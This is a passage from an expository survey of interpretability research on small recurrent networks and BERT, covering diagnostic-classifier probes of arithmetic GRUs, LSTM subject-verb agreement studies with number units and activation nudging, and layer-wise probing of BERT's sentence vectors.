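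Hupkes and colleagues trained each network on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numerals, using 3,000 of each length. Only 21 different expressions have one numeral and 882 have two, so the training set contained many repeats of these. The tests covered every length from one to nine numerals, including three, six, eight and nine, which were not in the training set.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, each with its own random starting weights and sample of expressions. The networks were very small, with two numbers per word vector and 15 units in the hidden state. A linear output layer turned the last hidden state into a single number, and training reduced the squared difference between that number and the correct answer.

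Three of the simple networks had high errors even on new expressions with three numerals, and it was unclear whether the other 17 had learned anything about structure. Most GRUs did well on new expressions, and their errors rose slowly as the expressions grew longer. Hupkes later trained 20 LSTMs, which also generalised. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes the same results less favourably, noting that performance "quickly deteriorates" with length.

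The GRUs made much larger errors on fully right-branching expressions, such as (a − (b − (c − d))), than on fully left-branching ones, such as (((a − b) − c) − d).

### A tree-structured network that researchers could read directly

For comparison, Hupkes and colleagues trained eight networks of a different kind, which receive the structure from outside. A separate program follows the brackets and applies the same small function to each phrase, starting with the innermost. The function takes the vectors of the left part, the operator and the right part, and returns one vector for the whole phrase:

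p = tanh(W_L x_left + W_M x_operator + W_R x_right + b).

All these vectors have two entries, so each phrase is a point in a plane. During training, a classifier took the vectors of two expressions and predicted whether the first had a smaller, equal or larger value. Six of the eight networks reached 98% to 99% accuracy, while the other two stayed at chance.

With only two dimensions, the researchers could draw what the function does. They called their analysis "project-sum-squash", after its three steps.

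- **Project.** The matrices W_L, W_M and W_R move the three parts to new positions. The learned vectors of the numerals lie along a diagonal in no obvious order, but W_L and W_R arrange them neatly along two lines that are almost at right angles. "Plus" and "minus" move in roughly opposite directions.
- **Sum.** The function adds the three projections and the constant b. The total lies near the horizontal axis for an addition and near the vertical axis for a subtraction.
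- **Squash.** The tanh function presses large values towards 1 and hardly changes small ones. If the total for an addition were (3, 0.3), for example, the result would be about (0.995, 0.29).

All additions therefore lie close to the vertical line x = 1 and all subtractions close to the horizontal line y = 1, and the position along the line encodes the value. W_L and W_R project points on these lines onto the same two ordered lines that they project the numerals onto, so the result of one phrase can serve as part of the next. Errors grew with nesting depth, whichever way the expression branched.

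This analysis explains how the network carries out each operation. The program set the order of operations, so the order needed no explanation. For the GRU, the researchers also had to discover the order, and they could not plot the network's 15 dimensions in a plane.

### Why plots of single units were not enough

Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the hidden units of the best GRU as it read three expressions. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the expression required a switch from adding to subtracting. The first unit had a negative weight in the output layer, while the twelfth hardly affected the answer. The tenth seemed to track how far the effect of a minus sign extended, and the last responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too.

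They also measured how often each gate had a value below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some units kept their old values much of the time, which suggests that they served as memory but doesn't show what they stored. Because such plots could give only hints, the researchers then wrote down procedures that a network might follow, worked out what each procedure would hold in memory after every word, and looked for those values in the hidden states.

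### Two procedures for a nested sum

Both procedures read from left to right and use a stack, a list from which the most recently stored item comes off first.

The **recursive procedure** works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the unfinished result and the sign in front of the bracket on a stack, then starts again from 0. At a closing bracket, it removes the last stored result and sign from the stack and combines them with the bracket's result.

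The **cumulative procedure** keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. To do this, it tracks the current sign, which determines whether the next number is added or subtracted in the whole expression. A minus flips the current sign, and a plus leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores a copy of the current sign, and the matching closing bracket restores it. *Diagnostic classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016), the workshop version of the study, called this the "incremental" strategy.

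The table traces (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) through both procedures. Each row shows the contents of memory after the word in the first column is read.

| Word | Recursive: result | Recursive: stack | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: sign | Cumulative: stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | (0, +) | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 5 | (0, +) | 5 | + | + |
| − | 5 | (0, +) | 5 | − | + |
| ( | 0 | (0, +) (5, −) | 5 | − | + − |
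| ( | 0 | (0, +) (5, −) (0, +) | 5 | − | + − − |
| 2 | 2 | (0, +) (5, −) (0, +) | 3 | − | + − − |
| − | 2 | (0, +) (5, −) (0, +) | 3 | + | + − − |
| 3 | −1 | (0, +) (5, −) (0, +) | 6 | + | + − − |
| ) | −1 | (0, +) (5, −) | 6 | − | + − |
| + | −1 | (0, +) (5, −) | 6 | − | + − |
| 7 | 6 | (0, +) (5, −) | −1 | − | + − |
| ) | −1 | (0, +) | −1 | − | + |
| ) | −1 | empty | −1 | + | empty |

After the 3, the recursive procedure holds −1, the value of (2 − 3). The cumulative procedure holds 6, because it has computed 5 − 2 + 3.

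The cumulative procedure works because any such expression equals a plain sum of signed numbers:

value = s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … + s_k n_k, where sᵢ = (−1)^mᵢ.

Here nᵢ is the i-th number and mᵢ is the number of minus signs whose right-hand part contains nᵢ. In the example, the 3 is in the right-hand part of both minus signs, so it counts as +3. The 7 is in the right-hand part of only the first minus sign, so it counts as −7. The running total is the sum of the terms read so far.

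The recursive procedure needs more memory than the cumulative one. By the last number of a right-branching expression with nine numbers, the recursive procedure has eight results and eight signs on its stack, while the cumulative procedure has only eight signs.

### From a procedure to a probe

A diagnostic classifier is a probe trained to predict, at every step, the value that a hypothesised procedure would hold in memory. For the example, the recursive procedure gives the targets 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, 6, −1, −1, and the cumulative procedure gives 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, −1, −1, −1. The inputs are the 13 hidden states that the GRU passes through. At step t the probe predicts

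y(t) = w · h(t) + c,

with the same weights w and constant c for all steps and all expressions. Hupkes and colleagues trained one such probe for each sequence of results, and another for the sign in the cumulative procedure. They kept the probes linear because they wanted them to read out values that were already present, without doing complex calculations of their own.

The test works only if the two procedures predict different values. In the example they do, since the two target sequences have a correlation of about −0.08. On a fully left-branching expression they never do, because all the opening brackets come before the first number. The recursive procedure then stores only zeros and plus signs, and both procedures hold the same result at every step. The test therefore requires expressions in which a bracket opens after a number.

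### The running total fits better

The GRU's hidden states matched the cumulative procedure much more closely than the recursive one. On 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, predicted values correlated with target values at 0.95 for the cumulative procedure and 0.52 for the recursive one. The probe for the sign was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numerals and 93% accurate on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative procedure and is unlikely to keep a stack of intermediate results.

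A network that held only the running total could still produce a positive correlation with the recursive targets, because both target sequences start at 0, end at the answer, and often agree in between. The correlation of 0.52 therefore does not mean that the network is partly recursive. The last step is also easy for both probes, because the network's output layer computes the answer as a linear function of the final hidden state.

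These figures come from the best of the 20 GRUs. Hupkes and colleagues did not run the same probes on an untrained GRU, a comparison that would have been useful because Conneau and colleagues' untrained encoders scored well on several sentence tasks. A linear probe could also have missed the recursive procedure's intermediate results, and a more complex probe might have done the arithmetic itself.

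### What does not fit the cumulative procedure

The probes for the cumulative procedure did very well on left-branching expressions and poorly on right-branching ones. The two versions of the study interpret this result in opposite ways. In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues called it "consistent with assumptions about the difficulty" of using a large stack, because a network can process left-branching expressions locally. In 2018, Hupkes and colleagues called it inconsistent with the cumulative procedure, which needs the stack for left-branching expressions but not for right-branching ones.

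The 2018 argument is correct for the running total. In a fully right-branching expression, all the closing brackets come after the last number, so no stored sign affects the total. But the argument is not correct for the sign that the third probe had to predict, because the last eight words of a right-branching expression with nine numerals are closing brackets, and after each of them the target is a sign from the stack. Also, when a bracket opens, the input so far doesn't show whether more numbers will follow its close, so the network has to store the sign even if none do.

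Another possible reason is that the signs are harder to work out in right-branching expressions. In a left-branching expression, each number after the first takes the sign of the operator just before it. In a right-branching one, the sign depends on whether the number of minus signs so far is odd or even. A network that relied partly on the nearest operator would do well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones. It could not rely on that rule alone, because the example above would then become 5 − 2 − 3 + 7 = 7 instead of −1.

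Paperno (2018), in *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models*, found a similar asymmetry with family and social relations. An LSTM had to name the person meant by phrases such as "Ann's child's enemy", given four people and four randomly assigned relations. With carefully paced training, it was always correct on left-branching phrases with three to seven content words. On right-branching phrases, such as "the enemy of the child of Ann", its accuracy never exceeded 26%, and guessing would give 25%. The comparison with arithmetic is limited, because a network doing arithmetic can update a total at every number. In Paperno's right-branching phrases, the only person's name comes last, so the network must remember all the relations until then or combine them without knowing whom they apply to.

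The probe's predictions also changed smoothly at every word, whereas the target running total stays constant at brackets and operators and jumps at numbers. Both versions of the study suggest that the network accumulates information more gradually than the procedure does. Part of the smoothness may come from the GRU's update rule, since even a bracket usually changes the hidden state a little, which can easily change a linear probe's prediction.

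Veldhoen and colleagues reported a further mismatch on the shortest expressions. Errors were relatively high for the total in expressions with one number, and for the sign in those with two.

### Other procedures that give the same values

A good fit with one procedure does not rule out others that produce the same values. Hupkes's thesis considers a variant of the cumulative procedure that uses the stack only after a minus. The variant produces the same totals and signs as the original, so the first probes could not distinguish the two. But its stack stays mostly empty on left-branching expressions, which would explain why the networks performed well on them.

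This variant has to track how far the effect of each minus extends. Hupkes trained new linear probes to predict whether the current word was within the reach of at least one minus, and how many brackets still had to close before that reach ended. The probes succeeded on nearly all the GRUs and LSTMs, which she took as confirmation of the variant. The support is indirect, because a network that stored every sign could also work out the reach of a minus from its stack.

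In the best GRU and the best LSTM, the probe for the reach of a minus gave high weights to several units. When Hupkes set all the weights but one to zero, however, a single unit in each network was unexpectedly enough to predict the reach almost perfectly. No single value in the GRU's gates was enough. The gates contained much clearer information about the reach of a minus than about the current sign, and hardly any about the running total.

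Alternatively, the network may store the numbers separately instead of adding them as it reads. For example, it could store 5, −2 and 3 in three separate directions of its hidden state. Since addition is linear, a linear probe could then add them and predict exactly 6, and the output layer could do the same at the end of the expression. With 15 units, the hidden state has enough room in principle, because an expression contains at most nine numbers. The network would still have to work out the signs, but the probe would do the addition. Neither version of the study tests for this.

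*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that a probe of a language model may also be reading the inputs when it appears to find a calculated value. In four models, changing one digit in a word problem left traces in the activations at the end of the prompt. In one of them, changing an irrelevant number or a colour word did too. A probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing either, since an ordinary probe read the copied digit with at most 52% accuracy even after 45,000 training questions. Merin proposes comparing each probe with one that receives only codes for the separate input digits, and counting only the accuracy above that level as evidence that the network combined them. A plain running total could never pass such a test if the comparison probe received the signed numbers, because that probe could add them perfectly.

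### Later tests of rival procedures

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, both examined and changed hidden states to compare procedures that networks might use to count. Their networks read between 1 and 20 items, then had to produce the same number of response symbols and stop. One procedure counts up during the items and down during the responses. Another keeps separate counts of items and responses and stops when they are equal. A linear probe for the number of responses still to come could succeed with either procedure, because that number is the current count in the first and the difference between the two counts in the second.

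To get round this, Grant and colleagues searched for a part of the hidden state that behaved like one of the procedure's variables. They replaced it with the same part from another sequence and checked whether the network then stopped where the procedure would. The GRUs and LSTMs had a single count that rose and then fell. The count varied continuously instead of taking cleanly separate values, like the smooth trajectories in the arithmetic study. The match with a procedure was sometimes only approximate, and small changes to the task could make it much worse. Grant and colleagues also note that any procedure has infinitely many causally equivalent versions, which they did not try to tell apart.

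The small transformers in the same study, which are the same type of network as BERT, mostly recalculated the count from the earlier symbols at every step. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses hypotheses about how transformers track a series of reorderings of a set of objects to predict how a probe's accuracy should change from layer to layer. If each layer combines neighbouring groups of reorderings, a probe at layer l should find the correct arrangement for a fraction 2^l/T of the T steps. With 16 steps, that is an eighth at the first layer, half at the third and all of them at the fourth.

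Results on arithmetic expressions also differ from those for the GRU. In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) examined two transformers trained on a large set of mathematics problems. They compared vectors directly instead of training a probe, measuring whether an operator's vectors were closer together in problems where its result was similar. The correlation was about 0.31 in both models, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they used the results of other operators in the same problems. In one model, the vector of a division sign in the first layer seemed to reflect the sum in the numerator, while its vector in later layers seemed to reflect the result of the division.

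This looks more like the separate results of the recursive procedure than like a running total. But the correlations alone do not establish that the transformers had done the addition, because a plus sign's vector that only contained copies of the two numbers beside it would also tend to be closer to the vectors of other plus signs with a similar sum.

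## How recurrent networks trained on text track sentence structure

Ordinary text doesn't mark where phrases begin and end, so a network trained on it must infer how they nest or manage without that information. In the translation study mentioned earlier, *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight trained LSTMs to translate English and similar LSTMs to reproduce English sentences. Their probes used the vector of a whole sentence to predict its voice (active or passive), its tense and the sequence of its largest phrases. They used the vectors of single words to predict each word's part of speech and the smallest phrase containing it.

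A logistic regression predicted whether a sentence was active or passive with 92.8% accuracy from the English–French encoder's vectors and 82.7% from the autoencoder's, while always answering "active" would have scored 82.8%. The difference probably comes from the training task, since a translator needs the voice to choose a French verb form, while an autoencoder can copy a passive sentence word by word. But the autoencoder's vectors may hold the information in a form that the probe could not extract, as with word content in Conneau and colleagues' autoencoder.

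### Phrase labels at different layers

Shi, Padhi and Knight also found different kinds of grammatical information at different layers. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer examined this more systematically in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (2018). They predicted each word's part of speech and the types of the three phrases directly above it in the grammatical tree. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, "cabinet" is a noun, its parent is the noun phrase "the cabinet", its grandparent is the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", and its great-grandparent is the whole noun phrase.

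Their probe had one hidden layer of 300 units. They applied it to four kinds of LSTM, trained for translation, parsing, labelling who does what in a sentence, and language modelling (predicting the next word from the words so far). The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, for two of them. The baseline assigns each word its most common label.

| Label | Baseline | Translation encoder | Language model |
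|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 92.7 (layer 1) | 93.6 (layer 2) |
| Parent | 81.9 | 90.9 (layer 3) | 92.3 (layer 2) |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 77.8 (layer 4) | 78.6 (layer 2) |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 67.5 (layer 4) | 64.2 (layer 2) |

Blevins and colleagues concluded that deeper layers capture larger phrases, whatever the training task. The translation encoder fits this well, but the language model fits only loosely because its accuracy on all four labels peaks at the same layer. Its second layer did help more with larger phrases, adding 17.2 points to great-grandparent accuracy and only 2.7 to part-of-speech accuracy.

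In a second task, the probe received two word vectors and predicted whether one word depended directly on the other. Accuracy on the language model's vectors rose from 62% at the input to 80% at layer 3. Neither task had an untrained baseline, and phrase labels can often be predicted from nearby words. For example, a noun after "to the" is very likely to be in a prepositional phrase. The probe could therefore predict these labels accurately even if the network encoded a lot about local patterns but little about nesting.

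### The agreement test

Verb agreement is a stricter test, because the relevant noun can be far from the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose grammatical number differs from the subject's. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected many such sentences from Wikipedia. One has the subject "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive", which takes "is" despite its three plural attractors.

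A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun fails on both sentences. Matching it to the first noun works on both, but fails on others. The next verb agrees with "toys" after "the toys of the boy", but with "boy" after "the toys that the boy", as in "the toys that the boy likes". These two openings have the same nouns in the same order, so a system has to take account of which phrase each noun belongs to.

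Linzen and colleagues first trained a small LSTM, with 50 hidden units, directly to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but most sentences are easy, and a version that received only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, compared with 46.4% for the nouns-only version. With four attractors, the error rate was 17.6% for the full network and up to 84% for the nouns-only version.

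The full network must have used words other than nouns to find the subject, but it depended heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% when no such word did, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

Linzen and colleagues also tested language models, which receive no labels for grammatical number. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the plural and singular forms of a verb, such as "write" and "writes". Their own model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a much larger one from Google chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. The researchers concluded that training a model to predict the next word was not enough for it to learn agreement.

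### Sentences without meaning

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) contradicted that conclusion. Its LSTM language model, trained with carefully chosen settings, was nearly as accurate on Linzen and colleagues' sentences as the network trained directly to predict grammatical number.

Gulordava and colleagues also dealt with a weakness in the test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They did this in four languages, making nine nonsense versions of each original sentence and always leaving at least three words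 between the two that had to agree. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and sentences | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| More frequent verb or adjective form, nonsense | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

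Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on original sentences and 88.4% on nonsense ones, only two to three points above the LSTM. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that language models "can construct abstract grammatical representations".

The evidence is stronger in some languages than in others. In Russian, an LSTM limited to a window of five words did almost as well as the full one, so the test required little long-distance memory. The English test had only 41 original sentences, of two types, and the average combines opposite changes. In nonsense sentences, accuracy on subjects separated from their verbs by an embedded clause fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. This is the English construction that most clearly involves nesting, and the drop suggests that meaning and familiar word combinations had helped considerably. Accuracy on pairs of joined verbs rose from 67.5%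 to 82.5%, apparently because the replacement words were less ambiguous than originals such as "need", which can also be a noun.

### Reading the subject's number at each word

Agreement scores measure only the network's output. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used diagnostic classifiers, the probes from the arithmetic study, to track grammatical number inside Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM. This network has two layers of 650 units. At every word, each layer produces a hidden state, a memory vector and the values of three gates, so there were ten components to probe.

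Giulianelli and colleagues took 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and labelled the activations at every word by whether the main verb was singular or plural. They trained one probe per component, then tested each probe separately on sentences where the language model gave the correct verb form a higher probability and on sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability. The table shows the average accuracy over all words, in per cent.

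| Layer and sentences | Hidden state | Memory | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct | 74 | 76 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| First, failed | 57 | 58 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Second, correct | 90 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| Second, failed | 62 | 65 | 61 | 60 | 60 |

The second layer's memory and hidden state carried the clearest information about grammatical number. Accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb and lower between them. This was puzzling, since the model still predicted the right verb after several intervening words. Perhaps the model kept the number throughout but changed how it stored the information.

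To test this, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe at each position and tested it at all the others. If the network always stored number in the same way, a probe trained at the subject would work three words later. They used sentences with the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. In sentences the network handled correctly, probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere. Those trained at positions 1 to 5 worked well on one another's activations, and the probe trained at position 4 transferred best. The network seemed to use one code for a number it had just read and another for a number it was storing for later.

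In sentences where the network failed, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the first two positions, before the attractor appeared, so an important part of the problem arose when the network read the subject. After the attractor, at positions 4 and 5, accuracy fell below chance, probably because the activations now held the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues took the drop to mean that the activations no longer held any information about number, but with two possible answers, that would have left accuracy near chance.

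### Nudging the hidden state

Giulianelli and colleagues then used their probes to change the network's behaviour. They trained four probes, one for the hidden state and one for the memory of each layer, and ran the language model on Gulordava and colleagues' test sentences. Just after the subject, they paused the model and used each probe to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They computed the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the activations and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the error. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

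For a logistic-regression probe trained with cross-entropy, the step is

h′ = h + η(z − p)w,

where h is the vector of activations, z is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, p is the probe's probability of "plural", w is its weight vector and η is the step size, which Giulianelli and colleagues set to 0.5. Take a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and a plural subject whose activations are (0.1, 0.9). The probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.23. The step adds 0.5 × 0.77 × (2, −1), which moves the activations to about (0.87, 0.52) and raises the probability to 0.67. If the probe had already been nearly certain of the right answer, z − p would have been close to 0 and the activations would hardly have moved.

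| Sentences | Agreement accuracy before | Agreement accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The starting accuracies are slightly below those that Gulordava and colleagues reported, and Giulianelli and colleagues could not explain the difference. In one sentence, which begins "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model at first gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the nudge at "estimate", the log-probability of "suggest" dropped from −5.70 to −6.44, while the log-probabilities of "suggests" and the words in between barely changed.

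A probe alone can show only that grammatical number is readable from the activations. Here the researchers changed the activations several words before the verb, and the network's own updates carried the effect forward. Probes on later words also became more accurate, even on the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction the probes found, or one closely aligned with it.

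The size of the effect is less certain. With 41 original sentences, the rise from 78.1% to 85.4% is three more correct answers. The result for the nonsense sentences is firmer, with 18 more correct answers out of 369, although those sentences are all variants of the same 41. The language model also did not become better at grammar by itself, since each nudge depended on the correct answer.

A network can also encode information without using it correctly in its output. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to restore missing suffixes in Basque, a language in which the verb agrees with more than its subject. Probes could recover much of the grammatical information needed to choose the right suffix even when the network had chosen a wrong one. But these probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

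### Two units for number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the individual units behind this behaviour in the same English LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the agreement test on sentences built from templates. Only units 776 and 988, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the difficult sentences. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

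| Example | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy probably greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys probably greet | 99.6% | little change | little change |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. General damage to the network would not produce such a specific pattern. Neither unit matters when the subject is close to its verb, so the network must also store the subject's number elsewhere.

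To find this second store, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe at the subject on all the network's units except the two, then tested it on later words. The probe worked for a few words, but at an attractor its score fell to nearly 0 (chance is 0.5), meaning it reliably gave the opposite answer. The remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun. This supports interpreting Giulianelli and colleagues' below-chance scores as a trace of the attractor.

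The two studies disagree about where failures begin. Lakretz and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 almost always held the right grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suspected that the short-range units interfered. Giulianelli and colleagues found that the number information was already faulty at the subject. Both accounts may be right, because Giulianelli and colleagues probed whole layers, where two units could easily have little influence, and used sentences from Wikipedia instead of templates.

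A number unit also needs some signal for when to store a number and when to keep it. In an LSTM, each entry of the memory follows

C(t) = f(t)·C(t−1) + i(t)·C̃(t),

where f is the forget gate, i the input gate and C̃ the candidate for the new value. With f near 1 and i near 0, the old value survives and the current word has no effect. Both number units showed roughly this pattern between subject and verb.

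Lakretz and colleagues searched for the controlling signal by training a linear regression to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. They chose the test words so that this number did not simply increase with position in the sentence. The regression explained 85% of the variance, and a few units had unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb came between them, and then dropped sharply. It had exceptionally strong connections to the number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates, so both number units tend to keep what they have stored while unit 1150 is active. Removing all the high-weight units also made agreement worse on most sentences with an attractor.

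### Hierarchy or an approximation to it

Lakretz and colleagues concluded that superficial rules could not fully explain subject-verb agreement in this network. One of its units marks the span from subject to verb across several kinds of embedded phrase, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule about the nearest or first noun.

Superficial cues still had a large influence. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tested the same LSTM on template sentences such as "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs". Capitalising the first word raised accuracy on this type from 65% to 84%. Hao suggests that capitalised "The", which occurs almost only at the start of a sentence, marks the noun after it as a likely subject. This cue depends on position rather than nesting. On sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", accuracy was only 69%, and fell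 to 57% without "that".

Hao still argues that the model matches verbs with their subjects. One method divides the model's preference for a verb form among the input words. When the model chose the right form, the subject usually received a larger share than the other noun. Across ten sentence types, accuracy correlated (0.65) with how often the subject received the largest share of any word. This is evidence that the model finds subjects, but it doesn't show how.

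Low scores can also reflect weak training. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), which introduced these templates, found that an LSTM scored far below people. In *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019), a better-trained LSTM matched or exceeded human accuracy on 7 of 15 constructions.

If a network has only one or two units for carrying grammatical number over a distance, it should be unable to carry two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this prediction in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), after finding similar number units in nearly all of 20 LSTMs. They used sentences like "The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids", in which the network must carry the number of "son" to "avoids" and, within that span, the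 number of "girl" to "loves".

When the two subjects differed in number, the network usually got the outer verb right but did worse than chance on the inner one. It had almost no trouble when the first verb came before the second subject, as in "The son says that the girl near the fathers loves". So the difficulty was keeping track of the grammatical number of two subjects at once. Italian students also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but stayed above chance.

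A stack, like the one in the recursive arithmetic procedure, would have kept the grammatical number of both subjects and returned the inner one first. The LSTM instead keeps one number across an embedded phrase and relies on recent nouns for the rest. This method is sensitive to structure and works for most sentences people write, but it only approximates hierarchy and fails at the second level of nesting.

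*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) proves that recurrent networks can handle brackets nested to any fixed depth, with a hidden state that grows only in proportion to that depth, so the limit does not come from the architecture itself. Sentences with two long dependencies open at once are rare in Wikipedia, and Lakretz and colleagues think the network's capacity reflects the text it trained on.

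## What BERT's sentence vector holds at each layer

BERT has no hidden state that passes from word to word, so researchers follow information through its layers instead. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) applied the ten sentence tasks of Conneau and colleagues to every layer. They concluded that BERT holds surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The scores support only part of this conclusion, though later studies often cite it.

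### Ten tasks at twelve layers

Jawahar and colleagues used BERT-base, which has 12 layers, 110 million weights and a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Google had trained it to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another in a text. For each test sentence, the researchers saved the CLS token's vector at every layer, then trained a separate probe for each layer and task. They repeated the experiment on an untrained BERT with random weights.

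In the table, all scores are accuracies in per cent. The fifth column lists every layer that scored within one point of the best.

| Task | Group | Best layer | Best score | Layers within one point | Layer 12 | Untrained, at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 | 69.5 | 92.3 |
| Word content | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 | 49.1 | 0.2 |
| Tree depth | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5, 6 | 34.7 | 28.3 |
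| Top constituents | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 | 76.5 | 44.6 |
| Word swap | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 | 86.4 | 49.9 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Subject number | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 | 84.0 | 66.2 |
| Object number | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 | 78.7 | 61.1 |
| Odd word | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Clause order | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 | 74.9 | 49.8 |

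The two surface tasks fit the claim well. Scores on both peak within the first four layers and are more than 20 points lower by layer 12.

The order of syntax and semantics is much less clear. The syntactic tasks peak at layer 7.3 on average and the semantic ones at 8.6, but without the odd-word task the semantic average drops to 7.75. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) called the conclusion "surprising" because only one semantic task did best at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then declined considerably. Those three are evidently subject number, object number and clause order, which lose about four points each by layer 12. But two syntactic tasks decline more, with top constituents losing 7.6 points and tree depth 6.6, so some information about sentence structure fades faster than information about number.

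For several tasks, the best layer also means little because accuracy barely changes over many layers. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12. With 10,000 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the peak at layer 9 could easily be due to chance. Tense accuracy therefore levels off by about layer 5, while word swap accuracy keeps improving until layer 9, which is the reverse of the claimed order.

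The result also depends on how the tasks are grouped. Subject and object number count as semantic here, although English grammar marks number on nouns and verbs. If they counted as syntactic, the average peak layer would be 7.0 for syntactic tasks and 10.0 for semantic tasks, which fits the claim much better. But the difference between the two groups nearly disappears if we compare the layers where trained BERT most outperforms untrained BERT. This is layer 9 for word swap, tense, subject number and clause order, and layers 9 and 10 for top constituents.

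### What untrained BERT reveals

Untrained BERT scores at chance on word swap, odd word and clause order, so BERT's success on these tasks must come from training. Untrained BERT starts from random word vectors, unlike Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM, which started from pretrained ones. On word content, untrained BERT scored 0.2%, compared with the LSTM's 88.8%. The gap between trained and untrained BERT therefore combines what training taught the model about individual words with what it taught the layers above the word vectors.

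Sentence length is the exception, because probes predict it from untrained BERT's vectors with about 91% to 92% accuracy at every layer, while accuracy for trained BERT falls to 69.5% at the top layer. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the model store more complex information and less about basic features such as length. Conneau and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy on length also fell as they continued training their translation encoders.

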